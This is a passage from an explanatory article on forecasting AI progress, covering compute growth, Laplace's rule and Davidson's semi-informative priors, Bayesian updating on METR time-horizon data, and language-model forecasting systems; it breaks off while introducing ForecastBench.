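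The recent acceleration is a problem for the strict version of this model, in which a fall in the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 would require compute growth to rise from fivefold to more than twentyfold a year. Epoch AI's long-run estimate shows no such rise, and METR found no acceleration in training compute at Anthropic. If compute still contributes what it did at the seven-month pace, it can account for at most about half of current progress, so the middle row of the table is more plausible. But new training methods may have made each unit of compute more productive, in which case a slowdown in compute growth would slow progress more.

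### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI gives these estimates of current growth:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5-fold |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49-fold |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |

Multiplying the second and third rows gives 5.2, close to the figure in the first, so higher spending accounts for most of the growth. The 90% interval for growth in training compute is fourfold to sixfold.

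The last row suggests that this pace can't continue indefinitely. The computing power of chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, though it isn't statistically significant. Leading companies can outgrow the total supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If a company with a 12.5% share grew its compute fivefold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would use all of the total after three years.

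Longer training runs have also contributed, with duration growing about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make no economic sense, and expects leading developers to reach that limit around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, unless developers add chips faster.

If growth in training compute slowed to the 2.5-fold pace of chip sales, the horizon's doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 6.3 months if all progress comes from compute, or to 4.6 months if half does.

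## Setting a prior and updating it

Forecasters can extrapolate test scores and computing power from past values, but the arrival of AGI has no past values to extrapolate from. Dividing past successes by past attempts gives a probability of zero, and the estimate would stay at zero until AGI arrived. A forecaster who thinks AGI is possible needs a better starting probability and a way to update it as evidence comes in.

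### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance q of success, and assumed a uniform prior, meaning that every value of q between 0 and 1 was equally likely before the first trial.

The same reasoning works for something that has failed to happen in n trials:

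1. If the chance of success is q, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − q)^n. This is the likelihood.

2. The prior is flat, so the posterior has the same shape as the likelihood. The area under that curve, ∫(1 − q)^n dq from 0 to 1, is 1/(n + 1), so multiplying by n + 1 makes the posterior probabilities sum to one.

3. The chance of success on the next trial is the average of q under the posterior, (n + 1) × ∫q(1 − q)^n dq, which equals 1/(n + 2).

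Zabell (1989) gives the general result for r successes in m trials as (r + 1)/(m + 2), which is the success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* explains the rule without calculus, using billiard balls. Someone rolls one ball, then n more, which all stop to the right of the first. These n + 1 balls leave n + 2 places in the left-to-right order for the next ball, all equally likely. Only one of those places is to the left of the first ball, so the chance that the next ball stops there is 1/(n + 2).

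### Why the rule misleads for AI

Researchers usually date the field of AI from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If each year since then is a trial, 70 have failed by the end of 2026, and Laplace's rule gives a 1/72 chance of AGI in 2027. After n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next k trials is k/(n + k + 1), or 12% for the next ten years.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) points out that the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. These numbers are absurd, because people knew even then that ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. The rule ignores this knowledge and lowers the chance of AGI only as years pass without it, so today's figures are also too high.

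The answer also depends on the length of a trial. The chance of success in the first ten years is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, avoid this problem by treating time as continuous. After T years without a success, their formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + t/T) that the next t years will also pass without one. For AI, this gives a 12.5% chance of AGI in the next ten years, whatever the unit of time. They warn that the formula is still too optimistic when few years have passed and there is good reason to expect a long wait. For example, one year into a project, it gives a 50% chance of success in the second year.

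The uniform prior causes the problem. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* notes that under this prior, a chance of success between 0 and 0.0001 is as likely as one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many processes rarely succeed.

### Choosing a better starting point

Davidson, who wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, kept Laplace's method but let the forecaster choose the first-trial probability p, the chance of success on the very first attempt. Laplace's one imaginary failure becomes 1/p − 1 imaginary failures. After n real failures, the chance on the next trial is

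1/(1/p + n),

and the chance of at least one success in the next k trials is k/(1/p + n + k − 1). Davidson calls the result a semi-informative prior, because it uses some general knowledge about research but nothing about how AI works.

With p = 1/300 and 70 years without success, the chance of AGI next year is 1/370. Over ten years it is 10/379, or about 2.6%, roughly a fifth of what Laplace's rule gives.

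Seventy years of failure have lowered this forecaster's yearly chance of AGI only from 1/300 to 1/370. The forecaster didn't expect even odds of success until 299 years had passed, so 70 years without it are not very surprising. For someone who started at 1/50, the same record would cut the yearly chance by more than half, to 1/120. Davidson concludes that the long wait for AGI is a good reason to doubt very high probabilities but can't justify very low ones, which have to come from an initial belief that AGI is extremely hard.

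Davidson chose p by looking at reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect. For example, if an ambitious scientific goal has a 25% chance of success within 100 years, then 100/(1/p + 99) = 0.25, so p ≈ 1/300.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most |
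| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Other major technologies that researchers are now pursuing | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The limit of 1/130 is based on the assumption that only two developments in history, the Neolithic and industrial revolutions, were transformative enough to count. Davidson settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value.

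The number of imaginary successes also controls how fast the estimate falls. Davidson normally assumes one, and assuming more slows the fall. If p is 1/100, then 100 failures lower the yearly chance to 1/200 with one imaginary success, but only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson prefers a number between 0.5 and 1, and the choice makes little difference when p is small.

### Counting research or compute instead of years

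AI research has grown faster than most fields, so a year of it may deserve to count as more than one trial. A typical field adds about 4% more researchers a year, so a shorter version of Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* counts each 4% increase as one trial and keeps p at 1/300. Using percentages allows for diminishing returns, because going from 100 to 200 years of accumulated work counts the same as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

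The number of AI papers had been growing by 11% a year, which corresponds to about 2.7 trials a year. If that pace has held since 1956 and continues, 186 trials have failed so far and the next ten years will bring 27 more. Under these assumptions, the chance of AGI within ten years rises from 2.6% to about 5%.

For computing power, one trial is a 20% increase in the compute used for the largest training run. This figure comes from an OpenAI result on image recognition, which suggested that 1% more research is equivalent to about 5% more compute. Davidson starts counting from the compute one dollar could buy in 1956. The largest run grew by almost 21 orders of magnitude between that starting point and Grok 4, or about 264 trials. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the next decade will add 88 trials, and the chance of AGI in that time is 13.5%. If growth slows to the 2.5-fold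 annual pace of chip sales, the chance is about 8%.

Davidson's own estimates, made in 2021, are for AGI by the end of 2036:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Growth in research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Growth in compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| All combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

For 2100, the combined range is 5% to 35%, with a central estimate of 20%. The combined figures also include a 10–20% initial probability that AGI is impossible.

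A forecaster who combines several rules like this has to update the weights on them too. Davidson gives the example of a button that, with equal probability, either makes a sound on half of all presses or never makes one. The chance of a sound on the first press is 25%. If the forecaster did not update the odds after each silent press, the calculated chance of a sound within three presses would be 58%. The true chance cannot exceed 50%, because there is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound.

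The same updating counts heavily against Laplace's rule. It gave seventy years without AGI a probability of 1/71, or about 1.4%, whereas the rule with p = 1/300 gave 81%. Anyone who gave the two rules equal weight in 1956 should now give Laplace's less than 2%.

Davidson also calculated that if there was still no AGI at the end of 2025, the central estimate for AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. 2025 has since ended without AGI. Most of the drop comes from having fewer years left, since five more years without AGI are only weak evidence.

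### What the prior leaves out

Choosing reference classes takes judgment, and Davidson accepts that others could reasonably pick values of p at least three times higher or lower. Reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold cheaply, which would point to a much lower p. Within Davidson's preferred range alone, the chance of AGI in the ten years from 2027 varies from 0.9% to 5.6%.

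The start date matters less if p is small. Starting in 2000, when people could first afford computing power comparable to the brain's, raises the 2036 figure from 4.2% to 4.8% with p = 1/300, but from 12% to 19% with p = 1/50. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, cuts the figure to 0.2%. Davidson replies that technology advanced far more slowly in ancient times. Weighting each year by its technological progress leaves only 139 trials before 1956 and raises the figure to 3.1%.

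Another objection is that research isn't a series of identical attempts. A LessWrong commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* doubts that a "first trial" for AGI means anything. In a discussion of *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a commenter argues that AGI should become more likely over time because technology improves. Davidson tested a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Its yearly chance of AGI starts very low, rises, and is within a factor of two of the simpler model's after a few decades.

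The two models agree only because neither includes information about how many steps remain. A forecaster who knew in 2020 that AGI still needed three independent breakthroughs, and who used Laplace's rule to give each a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, would put the chance of all three arriving by then at 0.8%.

The prior deliberately ignores everything AI systems can do, which is its most serious omission. It describes what someone might believe after going into isolation in 1956 and hearing each year only how much research and compute had gone into AI, and that AGI had not arrived. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the near-term probabilities too high, because the systems of the time were far from AGI. Now that AI can complete software tasks that take people more than a day, the omission probably makes them too low.

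Davidson answers that the prior is a starting point. A forecaster who arrives at 5% can then ask whether the remaining evidence supports a higher or lower probability. If good measurements of progress exist, as they did for the number of transistors on a chip, Davidson recommends extrapolating them directly. Evidence from other subjects also suggests that bare priors make poor final forecasts. According to *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information*, forecasts on the prediction website Metaculus were much more accurate than forecasts made by applying the rule of succession to similar past questions.

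### Updating on one year of data

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other.

Suppose a forecaster gives odds of 3 to 1 that METR's time horizon doubles every seven months rather than every four. A year later, the horizon has doubled 2.6 times, and the forecaster thinks this measurement has a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings. If the errors follow a bell curve, the likelihood of each hypothesis is proportional to exp(−z²/2), where z is the number of standard deviations between its prediction and the measurement.

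| | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 75% | 25% |
| Predicted doublings in a year | 1.71 | 3 |
| Distance from 2.6, in standard deviations | 1.48 | 0.67 |
| Relative likelihood | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Posterior probability | 56% | 44% |

The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.34, or about 2.4 in favour of the faster trend. The odds of the faster trend therefore rise from 1:3 to about 0.8:1, a probability of 44%. The measurement is much closer to the fast prediction, but the forecaster still slightly favours the slow trend because of the prior.

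The posterior probability of the faster trend depends heavily on the assumed measurement error. It would be 91% with a standard deviation of 0.3, but only 33% with 0.9. The larger value may be more realistic near the ceiling of a test. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings for that model alone, and measuring growth takes two such estimates.

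More elaborate forecasts use the same rule. Forecasters who fit models to task-level data apply it to many unknown quantities at once, and those who run simulations can apply it by giving more weight to the runs that match new evidence.

### How updating goes wrong

**Counting related evidence twice.** Suppose the Epoch Capabilities Index also rose quickly in the same year, and the forecaster multiplies the odds by another 2.4, raising the probability of the faster trend from 44% to 65%. Because the two measures cover many of the same models, most of the second update may count the same evidence again. The second likelihood ratio should compare how likely the index's rise was under each trend, given the growth already seen in the time horizon. If a fast year for one measure nearly always means a fast year for the other, this ratio is close to 1.

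The choice of prior can lead to the same mistake. Davidson warns that someone who chose a high first-trial probability because AI research was growing quickly should not also count that growth as extra trials.

**Leaving the true hypothesis off the list.** A rise of 2.6 doublings a year means a doubling time of 4.6 months, which was not one of the two options. If growth stays at that rate for five years, and each year counts as independent evidence, the forecaster will become 96% sure of the four-month trend, which is wrong but closer to the truth than the alternative. Including a continuous range of doubling times would solve the problem as long as growth stayed exponential.

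When data fit none of the hypotheses, the forecaster should look for a missing hypothesis or an error in the data. For example, if the horizon had doubled five times in the year, the forecaster's probability for the four-month trend would jump above 99.9%, even though that trend would produce a rise that large less than once in 2,000 years.

**Choosing the prior after seeing the data.** A forecaster who sees the 2.6 doublings might decide that the two trends had been equally likely all along. Multiplying even odds by 2.4 gives the faster trend 70% instead of 44%, because the same data have now influenced both the prior and the likelihood. The US drug regulator's draft guidance on Bayesian clinical trials describes the prior as information from before the study, and *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) endorses this definition. Older data still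 count as new evidence if the forecaster first sees them after fixing the prior, as *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013) explains.

This rule is hard to follow when everyone already knows the outcome. Davidson says a forecaster should not give a hypothesis a lower prior because it predicted AGI by now, since updating on AGI's absence will lower its probability anyway. But Davidson also adjusted some inputs until the resulting probabilities seemed reasonable, and argued against first-trial probabilities above 1/20 partly because they led to implausible conclusions by 2020. The final range of 1% to 18% may therefore partly reflect what already seemed plausible in 2021. Forecasters of shorter trends can avoid this problem by recording a dated prior before the next measurement comes out.

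## Fitting Bayesian models to capability data

METR estimates its doubling time in two stages. It fits a success curve to each AI model separately to get a time horizon, then regresses the horizons on release dates. The regression treats every horizon as exact, so one that may be wrong by a factor of four gets the same weight as one that is accurate to within a fifth. METR's bootstrap shows how uncertain the trend line is, but it doesn't change this weighting.

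A joint Bayesian model estimates the tasks' difficulties, the AI models' abilities and the trend in one calculation, so uncertainty about any of them carries through to the forecast. Suppose leading models scatter around the trend by 0.3 doublings, and a test measures one of them with an error of 0.3 doublings and another, near the test's ceiling, with an error of 0.9. Each model's influence on the estimated trend is roughly proportional to 1/(scatter² + error²), so the first model counts about five times as much as the second.

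A joint model also uses the fact that AI models tend to fail the same tasks. METR (2026) notes that this makes comparisons between models somewhat more precise than the estimate of any single model's horizon. If twenty models fail a task that its length suggests they should pass, the joint model estimates that the task is unusually hard, so failing it lowers the estimated ability of a twenty-first model by less.

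### The layers of the model

In early 2026, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a re-analysis on LessWrong, fitted a three-layer joint model to results from METR's January 2026 suite.

1. An AI model's chance of passing a task depends on its ability θ and the task's difficulty b, as in other item response models: P(success) = σ(a × (θ − b)). The slope a differs from task to task.

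2. Difficulty depends on the time t that a person needs, plus a random part e: b = c + k × log t + e. METR's method has no e, because it treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard.

3. Ability depends on the release date d through a chosen curve f, plus a random part u, since two models released on the same day needn't be equally good: θ = f(d) + u.

The 50% horizon h is the human time at which average difficulty equals ability, so log h = (θ − c)/k. If f is a straight line, the horizon therefore grows exponentially.

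The random part of difficulty is large. A ten-minute task that is one standard deviation harder than usual is as hard for AI as a typical 47-minute task. One that is two standard deviations harder is as hard as a typical task of nearly four hours.

Because no simple formula gives the posterior for so many unknowns, a program draws thousands of sets of values, with more probable sets turning up more often. Each set contains every difficulty, every ability and the shape of the trend. To forecast a date, the analyst extends the trend in each set until the horizon reaches the threshold. The middle 95% of the resulting dates form a 95% credible interval, a range that contains the true date with 95% posterior probability if the model is right.

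This interval is too narrow, because the re-analysis treated the human completion times as exact. Korenblit, a data science student, later added a layer for errors in those times. People's times on the same task had a long tail of very slow attempts, so on a logarithmic scale a Student's t distribution fit them better than a normal distribution. In ErnestScribbler's separate check, including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%.

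### Four curves that agree about the past

The re-analysis modeled ability with four different curves. The table gives the average date at which the 50% horizon reaches each threshold, with 95% credible intervals.

| Curve | Growth of the horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Exponential | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Superexponential | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
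| Power-law | Faster or slower than exponential, depending on the exponent | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | Levels off at a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which links it to AI that could replace a leading company's programmers. A month here must mean about 730 hours, because with a working month of 160 hours the linear curve would imply a horizon of under an hour at the end of 2025, when METR had already measured nearly five hours. On that curve, the horizon reaches a working month around the end of 2027, about nine months before the table's date for a 730-hour month.

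With the linear curve, the doubling time is 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval from 3.7 to 5.1. METR's own regression on models since 2023 gave 131 days, or 4.3 months, so the more elaborate model hardly changes the estimate of the recent pace. The choice of curve matters far more, as the linear and quadratic versions put the 125-year date two and a half years apart. The power-law curve allows growth to be slower or faster than exponential, and its estimated exponent favoured faster growth.

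The author compared the curves using leave-one-out cross-validation, which hides one result at a time, such as one AI model's record on one task. The score, called ELPD-LOO (expected log pointwise predictive density), is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the fitted model gives to the hidden results. A higher score is better.

The four totals differed by at most about six points. With 228 tasks and more than a dozen AI models, there are roughly 3,000 results to predict. A six-point gap therefore means that the probabilities two curves assign to a typical result differ by about 0.2%.

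However, this score is a weak test of the curves. When the calculation leaves out one of GPT-5's results, the others still largely determine its estimated ability, so the prediction depends little on the trend over release dates. Leaving out every model released after a certain date, as Epoch AI did in its hindcasts, would be a more demanding test.

A METR researcher replied that the more curved shapes would probably fit poorly if the data went back to GPT-2 in 2019. The author then added the older models and found that the totals differed by only about three points. Every smooth curve, however, fitted a visible bend in the data poorly. Korenblit fitted a line with a break and placed the bend in early 2024. To compare it with a straight line, Korenblit used Bayesian stacking, which weights the models so that their mixture best predicts the hidden results. The line with a break received 64%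 of the weight, which Korenblit calls "a lean, not a clear win".

### Why the data could not date a singularity

Another model used a curve that reaches infinity on an unknown date. The posterior for that date barely differed from the prior. This happens when the data are about equally probable under every candidate date, because Bayes' rule then multiplies all the prior probabilities by nearly the same number.

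In an invented example, two curves follow h = C/(T − t)^m, where the horizon h becomes infinite at time T. One has T in 2032 and the other has T in 2040, with C and m chosen so that both grow by 5.6 doublings between January 2024 and January 2026 and have the same values at both dates. Between those dates the curves never differ by more than about 8%, while METR's horizons are often uncertain by a factor of two, so nobody could use any realistic amount of data from those two years to tell the curves apart.

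Fitting such a curve without a prior still produces a date, which may look precise. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recall in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that in 1960 three researchers fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

### The dispute over 80% horizons

The re-analysis made a more contentious claim about reliability, that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. An 80% horizon can mean two things. The typical horizon is the task length at which an AI model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the task length at which the model completes 80% of randomly chosen tasks of that length.

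Three tasks of equal length might be easy, average and hard, with difficulties spaced two units apart on the logistic scale. A model with an 80% chance of success on the average task has a 97% chance on the easy one and 35% on the hard one. Its mean success rate is 71%, because the hard task lowers the mean far more than the easy one raises it. Its mean would reach 80% only on shorter tasks. A model with a 50% chance on the average task has an 88% chance on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. Its mean is also 50%, so the two definitions agree.

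METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The re-analysis gave a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. Its author argued that METR measured the typical horizon, but that users need the marginal one because they don't know in advance which tasks will be unusually hard.

The METR researcher answered that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. When METR fits its success curve, the data near one hour include every attempt at every task of about that length, easy or hard. This variation in difficulty flattens the fitted curve, which already lowers the 80% horizon.

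Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, agreed that the marginal horizon is the right one to report. But his own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. He suspected the difference came from tasks whose length METR had only estimated. The re-analysis counted errors in those estimates as real variation in difficulty, and more variation means a shorter marginal horizon. Barry recalled that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had measured times.

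The author conceded that it was wrong to say METR measures the typical horizon, but maintained that METR's figure doesn't clearly match either definition. The author also accepted that Barry's explanation could account for the very short marginal horizons, and said estimates at 80% currently depend heavily on the prior.

The claim of a tenfold error therefore looks wrong. In its March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in task lengths would raise 80% horizons by about 20%, and that using other reasonable success curves could raise them by up to 100%. If METR's horizons are off, they are probably too short.

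Nguyen and Fithian describe a way to settle such disputes with hidden data. A proposed 80% horizon receives a penalty of 0.8 for each failure on a task shorter than the horizon and 0.2 for each success on a longer one. The average penalty is lowest when the horizon is the task length at which 80% of attempts succeed, which is the marginal definition. Both of Nguyen and Fithian's models had lower average penalties than an improved version of METR's method.

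The dispute matters more for judging what current models can do than for forecasting dates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's typical horizon is about 26 times its marginal one, a gap of 4.7 doublings. Those doublings take 20 months on the linear curve. The re-analysis forecast that models would reach a one-month horizon at 80% success in February 2029 by the typical definition and October 2030 by the marginal one.

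### Averaging over curves

A forecaster who cannot choose between curves can give each a weight and combine their distributions:

P(T ≤ t) = w₁ × P₁(T ≤ t) + w₂ × P₂(T ≤ t) + …

Here T is the date when the horizon crosses the threshold, Pᵢ is the forecast from curve i, and the weights w sum to one. When all the curves fit the data about equally well, Bayes' rule leaves the weights close to their prior values.

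The table applies two invented sets of prior weights to the 125-year horizon at 50% success.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 60% | 10% |
| Quadratic | 20% | 45% |
| Power-law | 20% | 45% |
| Average date | August 2031 | June 2030 |
| Highest possible chance before June 2031 | 42% | 90% |

The last row follows from the credible intervals. Under the linear curve, the chance of arrival before June 2031 is only 2.5%, so even if the other two curves were certain to cross by then, Forecaster A's probability could not exceed 0.6 × 2.5% + 40%, or about 42%. The two forecasters used the same data and rule, so their forecasts differ only because of their priors.

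Neither of them gave any weight to the saturating curve. If one of them gave it 20%, the average date would stop being useful, because nearly a fifth of the probability would fall on "never". The median and the chance of crossing by any given year would still be defined. Li and colleagues found a similar problem in their model of AI speeding up AI research. If the strength of the feedback is uncertain and may be barely enough for runaway growth, the average wait is infinite even if runaway growth is certain eventually. With one illustrative prior, the median wait was 17 months, but there was a 15% chance of waiting more than five years.

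Even within a single type of curve, the prior on the curvature can also affect the forecast. The re-analysis used priors chosen by AI coding tools and did not test how much the results depended on them. A forecaster using this kind of model should rerun it with wider and narrower priors on the curvature and report how far the forecast dates move.

### How early an observer could detect acceleration

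With more data, an observer should eventually be able to distinguish a steady exponential from accelerating growth. Li and colleagues calculated how much data this would take under very favourable conditions. In their model, progress consists of separate ideas, each of which multiplies capability by the same factor. If progress is steady, the average wait between ideas stays constant. If it is accelerating, each new idea multiplies the rate at which ideas arrive by e^ℓ, because better AI does research faster.

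The observer sees every idea arrive and knows both the starting rate and the value of ℓ. After n waits, they must decide which pattern they are watching. After k ideas the logarithms of the two rates differ by k × ℓ, and the next wait provides evidence in proportion to the square of that difference. Adding this up over n waits gives about ℓ² × n³/6. The number of ideas needed for a 5% error rate is therefore, when ℓ is small,

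n ≈ 3.2 × ℓ^(−2/3).

If each idea speeds up research by only an eighth as much, the observer needs four times as many ideas.

Li and colleagues worked out examples in which capability initially doubles every 4.5 months and the feedback is strong enough to make capability infinite in finite time. They don't offer these examples as forecasts.

| Gain from each idea | Ideas needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left before the singularity |
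|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

The observer can recognise acceleration with most of the time still remaining if progress comes in many small steps, but almost too late to use that knowledge if it comes in a few large jumps.

A real forecaster has less information. Li and colleagues expect, but haven't proved, that an observer who didn't know the starting rate would need about 1.6 times as many ideas. If the strength of the acceleration is also unknown and could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of observations can guarantee a useful error rate. People who follow METR's series see a few record-setting models a year rather than individual ideas, and each model combines many ideas and is measured with a large error.

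However, the singularity in this model depends on AI research benefiting from each idea immediately. Li and colleagues prove that if there is any fixed delay before a new idea starts to help, capability cannot become infinite in finite time, although it can still grow extremely fast. Training runs take months, so some delay is realistic.

### The forecasts against later measurements

The last AI model in the re-analysis was GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so METR's 2026 measurements test the forecasts. The table compares two of these measurements with the values implied by the linear and quadratic curves. The linear figures come from counting back from September 2028 at 4.3 months per doubling. The quadratic figures are a rough reconstruction from a curve through the quadratic version's two average crossing dates and METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

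| Date | Linear | Quadratic | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 5 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| November 2026 | 21 hours | 46 hours | 27 hours (best public models) |

If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.9 doublings, as METR's interval for Opus 4.6 suggests, the February result is 2.3 times as probable under the quadratic curve as under the linear one, and the November result is 1.3 times as probable under the linear curve as under the quadratic one. A forecaster who started at even odds would have given the quadratic curve about 70% in March and 63% after November. Neither result is much evidence for or against the saturating curve, because its ceiling could be well above 27 hours and still be below a month.

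Kinniment and colleagues' doubling time of 3.6 months is just below the linear curve's interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months, which is also mild evidence for a curve that bends upward. But the November suite adds the longer and more open-ended tasks that Newsroom America described. If these are harder for AI than old tasks of the same length, 27 hours understates progress on the old scale, and the comparison should favour the quadratic curve more. Errors in the estimated times could shift the result in either direction.

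A joint model could handle this change better than a regression on published horizons. If enough AI models attempted both sets of tasks, it could estimate all the difficulties on one scale and let the relationship between human time and difficulty differ for the new tasks. It would also show how much wider the forecast becomes when many human times are guesses. The forecaster would still need to choose a curve, and should publish the date from each curve alongside the weights, so that a reader who considers a feedback loop more or less likely can recalculate the average.

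## Using machine-learning models as forecasters

In the methods described so far, the forecaster chooses a curve or a set of hypotheses. With machine learning, a program finds the pattern in past cases. Some of these programs train only on numerical records, such as years of daily sales. Others are large language models, which will give a probability for almost any question.

### Why numerical forecasters need many series

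An analyst trains a forecasting model by splitting each series into examples that pair a few consecutive values with the value that came next. The nine quarterly records in METR's time horizon series yield only five such examples if each uses four values to predict a fifth. A flexible model can memorise five examples and still predict the sixth badly, so analysts pool examples from many series that behave alike.

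The forecasting competitions Spyros Makridakis has organised since 1982 show how much pooling matters. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) compared methods on 100,000 series from fields including finance and demography. The six entries that used only machine learning all did worse than a simple average of three standard statistical methods. The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, fitted a statistical formula to each series separately and trained a neural network on many series at once.

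The next competition, M5, used daily sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores, or 30,490 series. The series shared weekends, holidays and price cuts, so a pattern in one helped predict the others. Most of the top entries used a program called LightGBM, which builds decision trees. A tree sorts the examples with yes/no questions, such as whether the day is a Saturday, and predicts the average outcome in each group. Each new tree predicts the errors left by the earlier ones. The winning forecasts were over 20% more accurate than the best standard method, but only 7.5% of the 5,507 teams beat that method.

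Machine-learning models have only a few short, overlapping data series on frontier AI to learn from. Tree-based models also can't extrapolate, because they predict averages of past outcomes. For example, a tree trained on horizons of up to 27 hours can't forecast a horizon of 270 hours. An analyst can train it on growth rates instead, but then it can't forecast growth faster than any in its training data.

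### Patents and papers

Machine-learning models have more data to learn from when the question is about technology in general. *Technological improvement rate predictions for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2021) sorts nearly all US patents into 1,757 technologies and estimates how fast each one improves. It predicts each rate from how central the technology's patents are in the citation network, since a technology that draws on many others can benefit from their advances. The estimates range from about 2% to more than 200% a year. Although the study covers millions of patents, the formula that converts centrality into a rate is based on only about 30 technologies with measured rates.

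Krenn and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting the future of artificial intelligence with machine learning-based link prediction*, built a network of more than 64,000 concepts from 143,000 research papers. Two concepts are linked if they have appeared together in a paper, and the task was to predict which unlinked pairs would appear together later. The best of ten methods used features chosen by hand rather than learning everything from the raw network. Such forecasts can suggest which concepts researchers will combine next, but they don't predict how capable the resulting systems will be.

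*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) comes closer to that question. It trains small language models on pairs of research ideas, using leaderboard records of which idea scored higher. The trained models predicted the higher-scoring idea at least as well as frontier models did. The method has so far covered only language-processing research, and it ranks ideas but does not predict how large an improvement will be or when it will come.

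Open-ended predictions are harder to judge. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, gave language models the literature of 52 topics up to various dates and compared the models' forecasts with later papers. Qwen2.5 models scored higher than GPT-4.1, while the newer Qwen3.5 scored lower. The Qwen2.5 forecasts were also broader, which made them easier to fulfil, but the study could not measure how much of their advantage came from this.

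### Asking a language model for a probability

A forecasting system built on a language model usually works in five steps.

1. **Retrieve.** The system breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for news and data, and discards whatever is old or irrelevant.

2. **Reason.** The model reads the results and writes out an argument before giving a number. In the prompt that Metaculus uses for its own bots, the model must state how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario each for "no" and "yes".

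3. **Sample.** The system repeats the process, often with several different models, because the same prompt can produce different answers.

4. **Average.** The median is a common choice because one wild answer hardly affects it. Answers of 55%, 60%, 62%, 70% and 95% have a median of 62% and a mean of 68%.

5. **Calibrate.** If events that the system rates at 90% happen less often than that, the forecaster can correct later answers with a formula such as log-odds(new) = a + b × log-odds(old), choosing a and b from questions with known outcomes. With a = 0 and b = 0.7, a forecast of 90% becomes 82%.

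Not every system includes every step. Cassi AI, a forecasting company, uses one language model to read the arguments from several others and produce the final forecast. Specialised systems of this kind are only about six months ahead of general-purpose models, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

The last step is the hardest to apply to AI progress because it needs many resolved questions of the same kind. A correction learned from elections and share prices may be wrong for benchmark scores.

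### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

The best-known test of these systems is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs with new questions about future events. Each round has 250 "market" questions from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and 250 "dataset" questions generated from records such as share prices. Scores range from 0 to 100. Epoch AI explains that 100 is perfect and 50 corresponds to an uninformed guess.

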